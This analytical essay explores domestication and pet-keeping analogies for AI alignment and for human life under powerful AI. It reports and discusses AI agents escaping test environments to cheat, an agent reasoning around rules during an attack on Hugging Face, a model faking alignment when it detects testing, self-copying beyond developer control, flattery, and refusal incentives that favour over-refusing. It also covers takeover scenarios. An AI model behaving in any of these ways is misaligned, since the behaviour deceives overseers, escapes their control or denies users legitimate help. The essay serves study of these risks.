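Staying alive would not guarantee people a good life. Even Greenblatt counts some people as dead though their bodies survive, such as those whom an AI rewired without their consent so that they approved of it. He does not count people as dead if an AI scanned their brains and ran them as computer simulations, provided they consented or would be content with this on reflection. Anyone who thinks a simulation of a person would be a different person should therefore expect more deaths than he does. Keeping people only as simulations might take a thousandth of the resources needed to preserve Earth, so an AI that cared very little about people might choose to do that.

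Yudkowsky and Soares, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that an AI's slight concern for people would probably be the wrong kind of concern. An AI that devoted a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish without safeguards, so that the first person to wish for humanity's destruction would get it. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for thousands of years, or count nematode worms as people and build a paradise mainly for them. Its other preferences could also interfere. Just as people who want to preserve nature might still remove parasites that cause terrible pain, an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might still want to change it.

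These examples don't show that a well-meaning AI would usually do something terrible. Christiano answers that if people wanted to help another species and it clearly hated their plan, most would try something else. An AI could likewise ask people what they thought, or leave them alone if it was unsure. It would not need a complete theory of human values to avoid a plan that everyone regarded as no better than death. In the same exchange, Soares says the discussion has moved him somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI might alter existing people to suit itself instead of killing them.

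Leaving people alone is a simpler aim than helping them flourish, so an AI could more easily get it right. But people left alone on one planet might have no say over anything beyond it, and they would be safe only while the AI's concern for them lasted. Christiano and Greenblatt both think an AI takeover would be very bad even if nobody died, because people would lose control of nearly all of the future. An AI that spared people would be beneficial compared with extinction, but it could still leave them much worse off than in a future they controlled.

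## Domesticated animals as a model for training AI

People control dogs, horses and oxen, whereas they would have no control over a stronger AI whose slight kindness they lived by. Over thousands of years, people have turned animals with wants of their own into safe and useful companions. A sheepdog does good work without knowing why the farmer wants the sheep in the pen. Some writers conclude that an AI could also do good work without sharing human values, if people trained it well and stayed in charge of it.

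*Domestication* means changing a population over generations by controlling its breeding so that it lives and works with people. Taming changes only one animal. A hand-reared fox cub may become tame, but its cubs will start life as wary as any others.

### Müller's argument

The philosopher Luise Müller makes a detailed case for this model in *Domesticating Artificial Intelligence* (2022). She begins from what she calls deep agential diversity, a condition in which some members of a society differ from the others in kind. Children have less moral ability than adults, but they are developing the same ability. AI agents, in her view, have no moral agency, no welfare and no moral standing. Her argument goes roughly like this:

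1. A moral agent can question the rules it lives under, help to change them, and follow them for the right reasons.
2. AI agents cannot do this.
3. Animals cannot do it either, yet people have made many of them safe to live and work with, through breeding, training and rules for their owners.
4. Those animals have *moral competence*, the ability to follow moral rules without being able to question or author them.
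5. So people should aim to give AI agents moral competence, and need not try to make them moral agents.

A dog can learn that biting the postman leads to punishment without knowing that it is wrong. Müller thinks this is enough for a dog to live safely among people, and that something similar could be enough for an AI agent.

Müller argues that builders of moral machines face a dilemma. They will fail if they aim at full moral agency, and if they settle for a machine that applies moral rules, they leave out the part of morality in which people argue about the rules and reform them. But Müller also settles for a machine that applies rules, and she acknowledges that many builders of moral machines want no more than that. An engineer who took her advice might build exactly the same care robot as one who took theirs. People would treat the robot differently, however, because Müller would give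 it no say in what the rules should be and would always want a person to answer for what it did.

She takes her principles for governing AI from animal ethics. What people let an AI agent do should depend on

- the type of agent, with more caution for more autonomous ones,
- its relation to people, so that a patient with dementia who depends on a care robot gets more protection than a factory worker who can switch a robot off,
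- the context, since fairness may matter most in hiring and avoiding harm may matter most in war.

Müller holds that if owners cannot make some kind of AI safe, society should ban it, as it bans the keeping of some dangerous animals. She also opposes fully automating decisions that need real moral judgement. People trust dogs to guide the blind, but would not let them make such decisions. Her principles are stricter than the word "domestication" suggests.

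### Partners, and who answers for them

In Science Friday's *Why Oxen Were The Original Robots* (2021), an interview about her book *The New Breed*, MIT robotics researcher Kate Darling says that comparing robots with people leads us to expect that they will replace us or rise against us. Comparing them with animals suggests a different future, because people valued animals for doing what people could not. Oxen, for example, pulled ploughs, and pigeons carried letters. Darling applies the comparison to PARO, a robot seal that calms people with dementia. It is a poor substitute for a nurse but works well where a live therapy animal can't go.

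In *What Human-Horse Interactions may Teach us About Effective Human-AI Interactions*, Jarrahi and Ahalt (2024) compare AI to a horse and people to its rider. A horse sees clearly along the horizon and flees quickly from danger, while its rider has sharper focus and makes the plans. Jarrahi and Ahalt recommend a similar division of labour, in which AI processes large amounts of data and people supply strategy. They also distinguish taming, which reduces the harm a powerful partner can do, from habituation, which adapts that partner's power to the setting where it will be used. A model that does well in a laboratory may fail in a hospital, just as a horse that is calm in a quiet yard may bolt in traffic.

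Riders also need to understand why a horse behaves as it does so that they can predict and correct its behaviour. Jarrahi and Ahalt accept that general chatbots do badly by this standard because they are opaque and inconsistent, and suggest using narrower models trained on good data from one field. They add that asking too much of a horse too early can spoil its later performance, and they want organisations to be similarly patient in expanding the role of AI.

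Partnership lasts only while each side has something to contribute. Darling said in 2021 that robots could perform tasks but could not completely take over anyone's job, because people deal far better with the unexpected. That claim was about the machines of the time, and it is less reassuring now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code. Jarrahi and Ahalt likewise assume that planning will remain a human strength.

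The comparison works better as a guide to liability. Darling points out that some of the oldest surviving laws, written on clay tablets, deal with oxen that gore people in the street, and that lawmakers have always found a person to hold responsible. Medieval courts, though, also put animals on trial, with juries and defence lawyers. She thinks people who blame an algorithm for an accident are repeating those courts' mistake. If we compare a self-driving car with a horse, we look for the person who trained it.

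Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio (2018), in *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, agree that people must answer for robots but reject the comparison with animals as a way to establish this. In their view, makers are liable because robots are manufactured products that can behave unpredictably. They argue that an animal trainer works with a creature that nature supplied, whereas people create a robot entirely, understand its circuits completely and write its instructions. *Are robots like animals?* (2019), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, quotes their argument at length and replies that domestic animals are not very natural after generations of selective breeding, and that some software is opaque even to its makers. This reply is stronger for language models, because their developers set up the training but do not write the resulting behaviour.

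Johnson and Verdicchio are still right that a maker has more control than an owner. When a bull gores a walker, the farmer is the obvious person to blame, because he looks after the fence and the breeder is no longer involved with the bull. A shop that rents an AI agent writes its instructions, but the developer chose its training, ran the safety tests and can still change it. If the agent breaks into a supplier's computers, a law that treated the shop like the farmer would let the developer off too lightly.

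Either approach also works only if the defendant can pay. A horse that runs loose in a market does damage that its owner or an insurer can usually cover. An AI agent running in a million copies might do more damage than its developer could pay for. Liability would then neither compensate the victims nor fully deter the developer.

### How the foxes became tame

In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began the best-known experiment on domestication. Charles Darwin had noticed that domestic animals of different species share odd traits, such as patchy coats and drooping ears. Belyaev suspected that breeders had produced these traits by accident when they selected for tameness. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) describes how he started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from Soviet fur farms. Someone put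 a hand into each fox's cage, and Belyaev bred from the foxes that reacted with the least fear. He then tested their cubs in the same way.

In about ten generations he had foxes that sought human attention. Some had white patches, turned-up tails or floppy ears. *Being a Dog*, a review of research on domestication, reports that the selected foxes also had far less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood.

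A standard formula in genetics shows what such selection needs:

change in one generation = heritability × (average of the chosen parents − average of the population)

Heritability is the share of the differences between animals that parents pass on to their young. If foxes average 20 out of 100 for tameness and a breeder chooses parents that average 40, a heritability of 0.3 means the cubs will average 26. Selection can work quickly only on differences that the population already contains. If every fox scored 20, the breeder would have no tamer foxes to choose, and the cubs would score 20 as well.

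Belyaev's foxes were already closer to domestication than the usual story suggests. Lord and colleagues traced them to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had bred foxes in captivity since the 1880s. These foxes were unusually friendly, and a 1922 photograph shows one lying in a promoter's arms. In 1928 that promoter supplied 65 pairs to start a fur-farming industry in Russia. Genetic tests on 24 foxes from Belyaev's experiment found only Canadian maternal lines. When he tried to repeat his work with wild river otters, few of them bred in captivity and the project ended.

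The evidence that tameness brings other traits with it is also weaker than its fame suggests.

| Trait | Foxes selected for tameness | Unselected foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% |

Lord and colleagues say that a trait belongs to a "domestication syndrome" only if it appears or spreads when selection for tameness begins, is more common in the selected population, and is more common among the tamer animals in that population. They found no species in which the traits reported in the foxes met all three conditions. The white patches already existed in Canada, where farmers bred for them. Both groups of foxes in the experiment were small, so chance alone could have produced large differences between them.

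Lyudmila Trut, who has worked on the experiment from the start, rejects this critique, according to Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*. She accepts only that some of the farm foxes, fewer than 10%, were not very fearful or aggressive. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* objects that the three conditions are too strict, because they exclude traits nearly all domestic animals have. A study of fox skulls, *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, supports the critics on one point. In its small samples, wild foxes differed more from both farmed groups than the farmed groups differed from each other.

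The critique undermines the claim that ten generations were enough to domesticate a wild animal, but nobody in the dispute denies that selection made the foxes tamer.

### From breeding foxes to training models

When developers train a language model by scoring its answers, they do something quite close to what Belyaev did.

| Breeding foxes | Training a model | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
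| Start with foxes that differ in friendliness | Start with a base model that can write in many different ways | The variety lies within one system |
| Put a hand in the cage and score the reaction | Set a task and score the answer | The model may recognise the test |
| Breed from the calmest foxes | Make the best-scoring behaviour more likely | Training alters the model directly, without parents or offspring |
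| Test the cubs and start again | Test the new answers and start again | Many rounds fit into the time a fox takes to grow up |

The foxes' Canadian history makes them a closer match for AI training. Belyaev brought out a friendliness that some foxes already had, and alignment training may largely bring out behavior that a base model has already learned from human writing. The conditions that Lord and colleagues set for side effects would be useful here too. Before blaming alignment training for dull poems, for example, we should check whether the base model already wrote them, whether they are more common after training, and whether the most heavily trained versions write the dullest.

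Breeding and teaching are separate processes for animals, but training a model combines them. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a scientific opinion on animals kept for fur, excludes the effects of an animal's own experience from its definition of domestication, because any captive animal can show them. A guide dog's puppies have to learn about traffic from the beginning, whereas every copy of a trained model starts with everything the original learned, including its faults.

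Minai asks whether developers could keep to a limited number of well-understood standard models, rather like species. People could then learn what to expect from each kind, as they have with dogs and horses. However, a fault in a standard model would appear in every copy at once.

A more serious difference is that a fox could not know why the hand was in its cage. It might have kept still out of terror, but it could not have pretended to like people in order to be chosen for breeding. The blood tests gave further evidence that its calm was real. A language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, so it might pretend to be aligned. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, which is their closest equivalent to a blood test, but Minai thinks this gives only indirect and incomplete information about alignment.

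### Dogs that refuse orders

A guide dog that refuses to lead its owner into traffic helps her by disobeying. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) wants machines to be able to do the same. She describes five steps that a machine would have to take, which are based on her earlier work with Peter Stone.

1. It keeps its standing goal in view, which is her safety.
2. It works out what she wants now, which is to reach the pharmacy.
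3. It infers her plan, which is to turn left and then cross the main road.
4. It checks the plan against both goals and finds that she cannot cross there safely.
5. It suggests another route, asks her what to do, or refuses.

The left turn itself is harmless, so a robot that judged one command at a time would obey it and have to refuse later at the kerb. Because the robot looks ahead, it can protect her and still get her to the pharmacy.

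*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models a guide dog and its handler mathematically. At each step the handler proposes a move, and the dog either obeys or refuses. If it refuses, they stay where they are. The handler knows which moves would take her straight to her goal, but only the dog can tell which moves are harmful. She gains a point for reaching her goal and loses one if she comes to harm. The dog gains a point for refusing a harmful move and loses one for refusing any other.

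The dog gets no reward for reaching the person's goal, so its aims differ from hers. In a one-step game this makes no difference, because the dog does best by refusing harmful commands and obeying the rest, which is what she needs.

In longer games the difference can matter because of what Hornig and Mirsky call a *safety trap*, a set of places from which no safe move leads towards the goal. For example, the handler might be at a corner where one street leads to her door and the other to a traffic island. Both streets are safe, but every step off the island is dangerous, so the dog gains a point each time she tries to leave and it refuses. The dog would therefore score more by refusing the street to her door, losing one point, and then obeying when she proposes the street to the island. After 50 refusals there, it would be 49 points ahead.

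Hornig and Mirsky argue that with the best play, the handler still reaches the goal whenever she can do so safely, because she can keep proposing moves that lead there until the dog would lose too much by refusing. In the example, this works only if she knows which street is which. A better remedy would be to reward the dog for the handler's safe arrival instead of for each refusal, but then the dog would share her goal. So a guardian with different aims can serve a person well in a simple setting, but the case for giving it that person's aims grows stronger in more complicated settings. The model also assumes that the streets never change and that the dog never makes a mistake.

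Mistaken refusals matter because they can outnumber correct ones when dangerous commands are rare. Suppose a robot refuses 99% of dangerous commands and 2% of safe ones, and one command in a thousand is dangerous. In 10,000 commands, it will refuse about 10 dangerous ones and 200 safe ones, so about 95% of its refusals will be wrong. At a kerb, a wrong refusal delays the owner by a few seconds, but she may stop listening to the robot. Mirsky warns that refusals that seem wrong can damage trust even when they are right.

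A guide dog's refusal is also easy to tolerate because it leaves things as they are. If the dog is wrong, its handler waits on the pavement. Mirsky describes bolder disobedience by more autonomous machines. A system that runs a farm might reject the task it was built for, and a warehouse robot might break through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. If the robot is wrong about the fire, it has taken explosives into the street.

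Mirsky wrote in 2025 that this bolder kind of disobedience was uncommon because it required deliberation that current machines were not capable of. A year later OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, but they did it to cheat, not to save anyone. Mirsky does not defend that sort of disobedience. For now she wants researchers to assume that a machine fully shares its team's objectives, to define clearly where it may act alone, and to leave ultimate control with its designers. She also notes that people already get chatbots to break their safety rules by presenting harmful requests as fiction. An AI that can set instructions aside could be persuaded to set aside its safeguards too, so those would need separate protection.

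### What keepers have that developers may lose

People control animals much stronger than themselves, such as oxen, by planning ahead and by deciding what the animals eat, where they live and which of them breed. Jarrahi and Ahalt use the rein as a symbol of human authority over AI, but a rein works partly because the horse cannot unbuckle it. Domestication depends on people planning better than the animals they keep, and an AI that planned better than its keepers would threaten that advantage.

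Animals also cannot copy themselves, so a farmer can end a line of vicious bulls by keeping one bull away from the cows. Minai expects that generally intelligent machines could easily replicate their minds and rapidly improve them. Müller uses the anthropologist Melinda Zeder's definition of domestication, which requires people to have significant control over reproduction. By that definition, a model that copied itself to a computer outside its developer's control would no longer be domesticated, however well its developer had trained it. Developers are also starting to give AI some of the breeder's work. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, one Claude model helped to align another.

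Many of the animals people domesticated could come to like them. Lord and colleagues define tamability as how easily an animal forms social bonds with other species, and the friendly Canadian foxes were evidently tamable. Minai points out that AI agents will lack ties of kinship and will not age and die on the timescale of most animals. A dog wants company even when nobody is training it, which gives it a reason to stay with its owner. A language model can write movingly about loyalty because people have, but that does not show that it needs company.

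Minai wants engineers to build AI agents more like animals, but he lists self-preservation among the most basic animal drives and says it gives rise to others, such as the pursuit of dominance. Engineers who copied animal drives would have to leave out self-preservation or build in one of the motives that people most fear in AI.

Domestication also gave people time to learn. The farmers of Prince Edward Island had kept foxes for about 70 years before Belyaev began, and dogs have lived with people for thousands of years. A bad dog could hurt only a few people before its owner got rid of it. Computers can repeat the selection step many times in a week, but that doesn't give people generations of experience with the result. A developer may release a model to the whole world when nobody has worked with it for more than a few months.

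Finally, good behaviour may depend on who is watching. A dog may keep off the sofa while its owner is at home and lie on it when she is out. This does little harm, and the dog still counts as morally competent on Müller's definition, which allows for good behaviour that comes from training, habit or coercion. Minai calls the result of current alignment methods "a thin veneer of civility", which users can strip away with carefully written requests. Teaching values early, as he recommends, might make good behaviour more robust, but developers would still need a way to find out how a model behaves when its input gives no sign that it is being observed.

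### Müller's premises in 2026

Müller wrote when GPT-3 was new and impressive, and two of her assumptions are now outdated. She says that AI agents can operate only in a limited domain, mostly within the practice for which people deploy them. That fairly described programs that played Go or sorted job applications. But a developer can now sell the same model to a hospital, a bank and a novelist. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also showed that a system can leave the setting where its developer put it.

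Her principle that the rules should depend on context still holds after this change, but regulators would have to apply it to each use of a model instead of to the model as a whole. They could also require models to be limited to particular domains again. The narrow models that Jarrahi and Ahalt recommend would be closer to working animals, but the models' owners would have to give up much of what makes general systems attractive.

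Müller also assumes that AI agents cannot reflect on moral rules, but current models can argue about whether a rule is fair and suggest a better one. She could reply that a model can produce arguments without being moved by them, and no conversation with a model will settle whether it is. But her conclusion depends less on this premise than it seems to, because even if an AI could reflect on its rules, we might still want it to follow them while we found out whether its reflections were good.

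The premise matters more for safety. A dog that has learned not to bite cannot reason its way to an exception, but the agent that made excuses for its part in the Hugging Face attack could reason about a rule well enough to get around it. Some of the other agents refused to join in, so this ability can also support good conduct. These systems no longer fit neatly between an animal that cannot question rules and a person who can be trusted to question them. A trainer who treats them as clever dogs will miss the most distinctive way they can go wrong, which is by reasoning their way around rules.

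### If AI systems can suffer

Müller accepts one large difference between AI agents and animals. Animals can suffer, so people owe them something in return for their work. A guide dog or farm animal might be entitled to medical care and retirement. She says AI agents have no inner life, so people may give them all the burdens of working together and keep all the benefits.

Johnson and Verdicchio make the same distinction their main objection to the comparison. According to the University of Bergen's summary, they grant that robots, like animals, can be trained, win people's affection, and help or harm. But they argue that animals suffer and robots do not, and they expect this to remain true of future robots. Philosophical Disquisitions replies that they assert this without much argument. It argues that we judge others' feelings by behaviour because we cannot observe them directly, so a robot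 that behaved in every way like a suffering animal would deserve the same concern.

Behaviour is poorer evidence of pain in language models than in dogs, because a model learns from human descriptions of pain and its developer can then train it to report pain or deny it. This makes one of Johnson and Verdicchio's suggestions risky. They discuss the worry, which Darling shares, that people who are cruel to robots may become crueller to one another. They doubt the evidence for this, but say that if it proved true, designers could make robots that show no signs of suffering. That would be sensible if robots could not suffer, but if they could, it would hide their suffering, just as breeding pigs that cannot squeal would hide theirs.

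The comparison with animals also gives reason to worry about how people might treat AI. Domestication made pigs and chickens useful and fairly safe, and people now keep enormous numbers of them in conditions that often make them miserable. Belyaev's foxes descended from animals bred for their pelts. Alignment would not prevent something similar from happening to AI, since a perfectly obedient system would be the easiest to mistreat. By Müller's principle that people owe more to animals with richer experience, they might owe a great deal to a capable AI that could suffer.

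We do not know whether any AI system can suffer, but even a small chance is important because a company can run so many copies of a model. If there is a 1% chance that a model can suffer and a company runs a million copies of it, the expected number of sufferers is 10,000. The actual number would probably be either a million or zero, since the copies are alike.

Taking suffering seriously would also limit how much control people could fairly use. Philosophical Disquisitions recalls how the neuroscientist José Delgado put electrodes in a bull's brain and stopped its charge by remote control. Such implants would prevent many accidents, yet no law requires farmers to use them, and the blog suggests that this is mainly because we would think it cruel. Developers now read and rewrite the inner workings of their models without such hesitation. If AI systems had welfare, people would have to decide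 how much safety to give up for its sake, as they already do with bulls. The decision would be harder with AI, because it could do more damage than a bull.

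## Pets as a model for people living under AI

Comparing AI to a sheepdog or a bull puts people in the place of the farmer. An older comparison makes the machine the keeper and people the animals. Some find it comforting, because a dog can live well with an owner who is far more powerful and wants different things. The owner cares about her job and the dog about squirrels, but she still feeds the dog and takes it to the vet when it is ill. If AI became more powerful than people without sharing their values, perhaps people could live in the same way.

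### From Butler to Shannon

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed in a Christchurch, New Zealand, newspaper in June 1863, Samuel Butler applied the theory of evolution to machinery. He wrote that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants, and that human choices did for them what natural selection does for living things. He predicted that people would eventually be the inferior race and would become "to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man". He thought people would probably be better off than in their "present wild state".

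The same letter ends by calling for war to the death against every machine. Butler added that if people found such a war impossible, this proved their servitude had begun. He was partly joking (he also finds a vestigial organ on a tobacco pipe), so it is hard to tell how much of the comfort or the alarm he meant. In his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, Butler gave the comparison to the fictional writer of a treatise against machines, who complains that many people accept "so dishonourable a future" because they expect to be comfortable in it.

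Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, used the comparison as a warning. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about an early robot, reports a conversation about computers that might one day run a country's economy or defences. Minsky said that switching off such a system would be like cutting off the country's food supply. He said that once computers had control, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the computers allowed it, adding, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." In the article, this is the best outcome for people who have become helpless, though the remark sounds mildly hopeful when quoted alone.

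According to American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Minsky made a gloomier prediction in about 1967, that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets". The *Life* article is firmer evidence of what he said, because Darrach interviewed him. Minsky may not have meant either line as a considered forecast. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”* (Horgan, 2026), a former associate of Minsky's advises the writer not to use any outrageous remark that Minsky would not repeat three times.

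Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, has a reputation for welcoming the prospect of people becoming pets to machines. That reputation rests largely on two separate remarks that somebody joined together. Within a week of Shannon's death, Fehlinger (2001), in *A sentiment from the late Claude Shannon, via Omni Magazine*, passed on a quotation in which Shannon foresees people being to robots what dogs are to humans and immediately adds, "I am rooting for the machines." In the interview in Liversidge (1987), *Profile of Claude Shannon*, the two remarks are far apart. Shannon said he was rooting for machines after Liversidge asked whether strong chess computers depressed him. He mentioned dogs later, when they were discussing whether a robot could be a friend. *Omni* ran the interview in a slightly different form, so its editors may have joined the remarks. Shannon was comparing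 abilities, and Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory* reports that he doubted machines would take over.

In 2015, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk made the comparison much more widely known. Wozniak came to find the idea of being a family pet rather pleasant, while Musk, like Minsky, thought people would be lucky to be kept as pets.

### What the hopeful version has to assume

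None of these remarks amounts to an argument, but it is possible to build one from them:

1. A much more powerful AI would want people around.
2. It would want them as they are.
3. A kept life would be good for the people who lived it.
4. So people could live well under an AI that did not share their values.

The conclusion depends on all of the first three claims. If the first has an 80% chance of being true, and the second and third each have an 80% chance given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all three are true is only about 51%.

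### Would an AI want people around?

Butler wrote that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people to feed them, repair them and build their young. He saw that this reason would hold only until machines could reproduce, and he expected people to help them do so, since nothing would please people more than "a fertile union between two steam engines". AI systems still need people to make chips and run power stations, but companies have a strong incentive to automate that work too.

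Pets are a poor guide to why the strong keep the weak. Brian Kateman, who campaigns for people to eat fewer animal products, writes in the Los Angeles Times' *The real AI nightmare* that the United States alone holds billions of animals in captivity for omelettes, burgers and shoes. Even if each of the country's roughly 130 million households kept five dogs, and "billions" meant only two billion, farmed animals would outnumber the dogs by three to one. Most of the animals that people keep are therefore not companions, and they suffer because of what their keepers want from them.

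Butler, however, thought that eating meat had added far more to animals' happiness than it had taken away, presumably because so many of them would otherwise never have lived. That might be true of a sheep on a New Zealand hillside in 1863, but it is much harder to believe of a hen in a crowded shed. If the hen's life is bad, adding a billion more like it makes things worse.

An AI could have a reason to farm people, although a defender of the comparison could answer, with Butler, that machines cannot eat them. If training left an AI seeking high ratings from people, as it did with the chatbot that learned to flatter, the AI would need to keep people alive to give those ratings. It might get the most ratings by keeping people as livestock, fed just well enough to press a button all day, even though nobody had set out to be cruel to them.

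People's treatment of wild animals is a different kind of warning. People weren't hostile to most wild animals but had no use for them and wanted their land for something else. Past usefulness didn't protect animals either. In ancient Syria, breeders crossed wild asses with donkeys to produce hybrids that pulled wagons, until horses did the job better. Hunters later drove the Syrian wild ass to extinction.

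People would be pets in the proper sense only if an AI wanted their company. Humans want company because they evolved in families and groups, and a dog partly satisfies that want by responding to faces and voices. An AI trained on human writing might pick up a similar want, just as it might come to care slightly about people. It might equally prefer the company of other AI systems, which could keep up with its conversation. Comparing people to pets doesn't help us decide between these possibilities, because the comparison only works if the AI is already fond of people.

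### Would it want them as they are?

Suppose an AI did want human company. People once wanted wolf-like animals near their fires, and today they mostly have dogs. Over thousands of years, owners and breeders changed the animals' size, coat, temper and face to suit themselves. Some of these changes harm the dogs. An English bulldog may struggle to breathe on a warm day because its face is so flat, and breeders made it flat because people liked the look.

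Owners could reshape their pets only by breeding them, which is slow. A powerful AI might edit people's genes or rewire their brains, and could make as much change in a generation as breeding made in ten thousand years. It could also replace people, much as Soares expects an AI to build better trading partners for itself. An AI that liked being thanked or asked questions could build something to do that more reliably than people do.

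Many owners love their pets. They pay for operations and mourn for months, and a few spend tens of thousands of dollars on cloning an animal that has died. It would be unfair to say that such owners want a product. But people can easily love an individual animal without caring whether its line continues. An owner who sits up all night with a sick dog may have had it neutered, and may choose a calmer breed next time.

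The same could happen to people without any cruelty. An AI might look after eight billion people devotedly but let each couple have only one child. The population would halve in each generation. After ten generations, or about 300 years, fewer than eight million people would be left, and every one of them might have had a long and cherished life. If the AI also chose which couples had the child, and preferred those who argued least, the last generations would also be docile.

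This change might matter even if the docile descendants were happy. They would not miss their ancestors' love of argument, just as a spaniel does not miss being a wolf. But people alive now have hopes for what humanity will become, and few of them hope for this. The descendants' happiness would also no longer be evidence that the keeper was doing well. We can normally learn something about a hotel from whether its guests are content, but not if the hotel can alter the guests until they like the food.

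The best counterexample to all this is conservation, because conservationists want wild animals as they are. They try to keep zoo-bred wolves fit for the wild, and would see it as a failure if the wolves developed floppy ears. An AI might value humans in this way because they wrote the text it learned from. But conservationists mostly protect populations rather than individual animals, so even in a well-run reserve, wolves starve and eat deer alive.

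| Keeper | What the keeper wants | Are the animals altered? | Does each animal get care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet owner | Company | Often, by breeding and neutering | Usually |
| Farmer | A product | Yes, for a higher yield | As far as it pays |
| Conservationist | A wild population | As little as possible | Rarely |

The hopeful argument needs a keeper who leaves people unaltered and also looks after each of them. None of the usual keepers does both, because someone who cares about an animal's comfort will be tempted to remove whatever makes it uncomfortable, including parts of its nature. An AI could still do both, but it would have to care about which parts of their nature people want to keep. That is much closer to human values than an owner's fondness for a pet.

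### Comfort and its price

Jones (2026) takes the comfort of a pet's life seriously in *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London. Jones, a computer scientist, has two dogs that eat good food without hunting, get healthcare without paying for it, and have a secure place in a household. Their ancestors gave up freedom and risk for this without being forced. Some wolves lingered near campfires for warmth and scraps, and a new relationship formed over generations. Jones asks where the campfires of AI are, and who is choosing to sit beside them.

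In this version of the comparison, people could end up living like pets just because companies sell convenience and people keep buying it. This would require neither a takeover nor an AI that wants pets. Jones distinguishes several kinds of life that could result.

| Life | What the AI does | What people keep or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | Orders the groceries, spots illness before any symptoms, arranges company | Effort and scarcity go, and so do choice and the habit of providing for oneself |
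| Cat | Helps but does not supervise | People can refuse, ignore it or leave |
| Reptile | Designs the surroundings | People choose, but only within boundaries set for them |
| Bird | Keeps people safe in a rigid system | Intelligence and creativity survive with too little room |
| Fish | Engineers the whole environment | Health lasts as long as the system stays kind and competent |

The cat's life is the most attractive on the list for anyone who values independence, but that independence depends on there being mice to hunt outside the home. If AI systems owned the farms, the housing and the power supply, people would still have the right to leave, but it would be worth very little because anyone who refused the systems' help would have nowhere to go.

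Jones finds early signs of domestication in the care of old people. Sensors in the home can now track an old man's movements, learn his routine, detect a fall and call for help. The sensors may save his life, and his children will probably welcome them. But someone else decides what counts as normal. If he starts walking around at three in the morning because he enjoys the quiet, the system may report a problem.

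A project at Swansea University, where Jones works, used data from the home differently. The designers worked with older people and gave the data back to them as heat maps, physical objects and AI-written stories, so that they could interpret their own lives. Jones presents this as a shift from being managed to having more power, but does not report whether it made the participants healthier or happier. Still, the project shows that similar sensors can serve either purpose. A household may gradually come to live like the dog because of what someone chose to build, even though the technology allows other uses.

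### A kind master

Whether living like a pet dog would be good for people depends partly on what makes a life go well. Someone who thinks only pleasure and pain matter could conclude that people kept in comfort live better than most people in history. Others think running one's own life is valuable even when it brings less comfort.

The philosopher Philip Pettit states the second view precisely. He argues that a slave with a kind master is unfree even when the master lets him do as he likes, because the master could interfere whenever he wished and the slave has no control over whether he does. Pettit calls being subject to this power *domination*, whether or not the master uses it. He therefore rejects the common idea that you are free if nobody interferes with you, since it would count the slave as free whenever the master left him alone.

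Suppose an AI gives a woman a house, an income and a studio to paint in. In thirty years it has never refused her anything, but it could take everything away tomorrow, and no court or election could stop it. If freedom is the absence of interference, she is free. On Pettit's account she is dominated, and this may affect what she paints. She might avoid painting a picture that makes fun of the AI because, although it has never objected to a picture, she cannot be sure that it never will.

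Pettit argues that power does not dominate people when they share control of it, through laws that bind officials, courts that hear complaints and elections that remove governments. Everybody lives under some greater power, and a government could also ruin the woman if it chose. But it does not dominate her if she shares control of it in these ways. A dog has no such control, however fond its owner is, and Minsky's imagined pets would have lost it.

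A better reply is to suppose that the AI's kindness were so deeply fixed that it could no more evict her than a loving mother could sell her baby. The woman would then have little to fear, and her caution about the painting would be a mistake. But her comfort would still depend on the AI's character and not on anything she could do, and Pettit would still call that domination. People disagree about whether it would be bad in itself. The practical worry is easier to settle, because nobody knows how to fix an AI's kindness that firmly or how to check that it has been done. As long as that is so, people would be much safer if they could contest an AI's decisions.

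### Citizens, or no pets at all

Critics of pet-keeping disagree about whether the weaker party can get a fair deal. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue in *Zoopolis* (2011) that people should treat domesticated animals as fellow citizens. In their view, people owe these animals a secure home, care, and a share in decisions about the common good, because people brought them into human society and made them dependent. Those who know a dog well can learn what it wants and speak for it. Donaldson and Kymlicka think dependence is not shameful, since everyone is dependent at some time, but that dependents should have rights and some scope to act for themselves. They compare wild animals instead to sovereign nations, whose territory outsiders should not colonise.

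Both ideas also apply to people under AI, and in one respect more easily, because people can speak for themselves. They might be citizens of a society run mostly by AI, with rights to housing and medicine and a say in the rules, or a sovereign people with their own land. Either would be much better than being pets. But *Zoopolis* asks humans, the stronger party, to restrain themselves, and dogs will become citizens only if humans agree. People who relied on the same appeal to an AI would need the AI to be just, and an AI with strange aims might understand the argument completely and still not act on it.

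The legal scholar Gary Francione thinks no reform can fix the relationship between pets and their owners. A pet is legally property, so its owner largely decides what its interests are worth. Even if the law changed, a dog would still depend on a human to decide when it eats, when it goes out and whether it meets another dog. Breeders have selected dogs for this dependence, and dogs cannot outgrow it. Francione concludes that people should look after the domesticated animals that already exist and stop breeding more.

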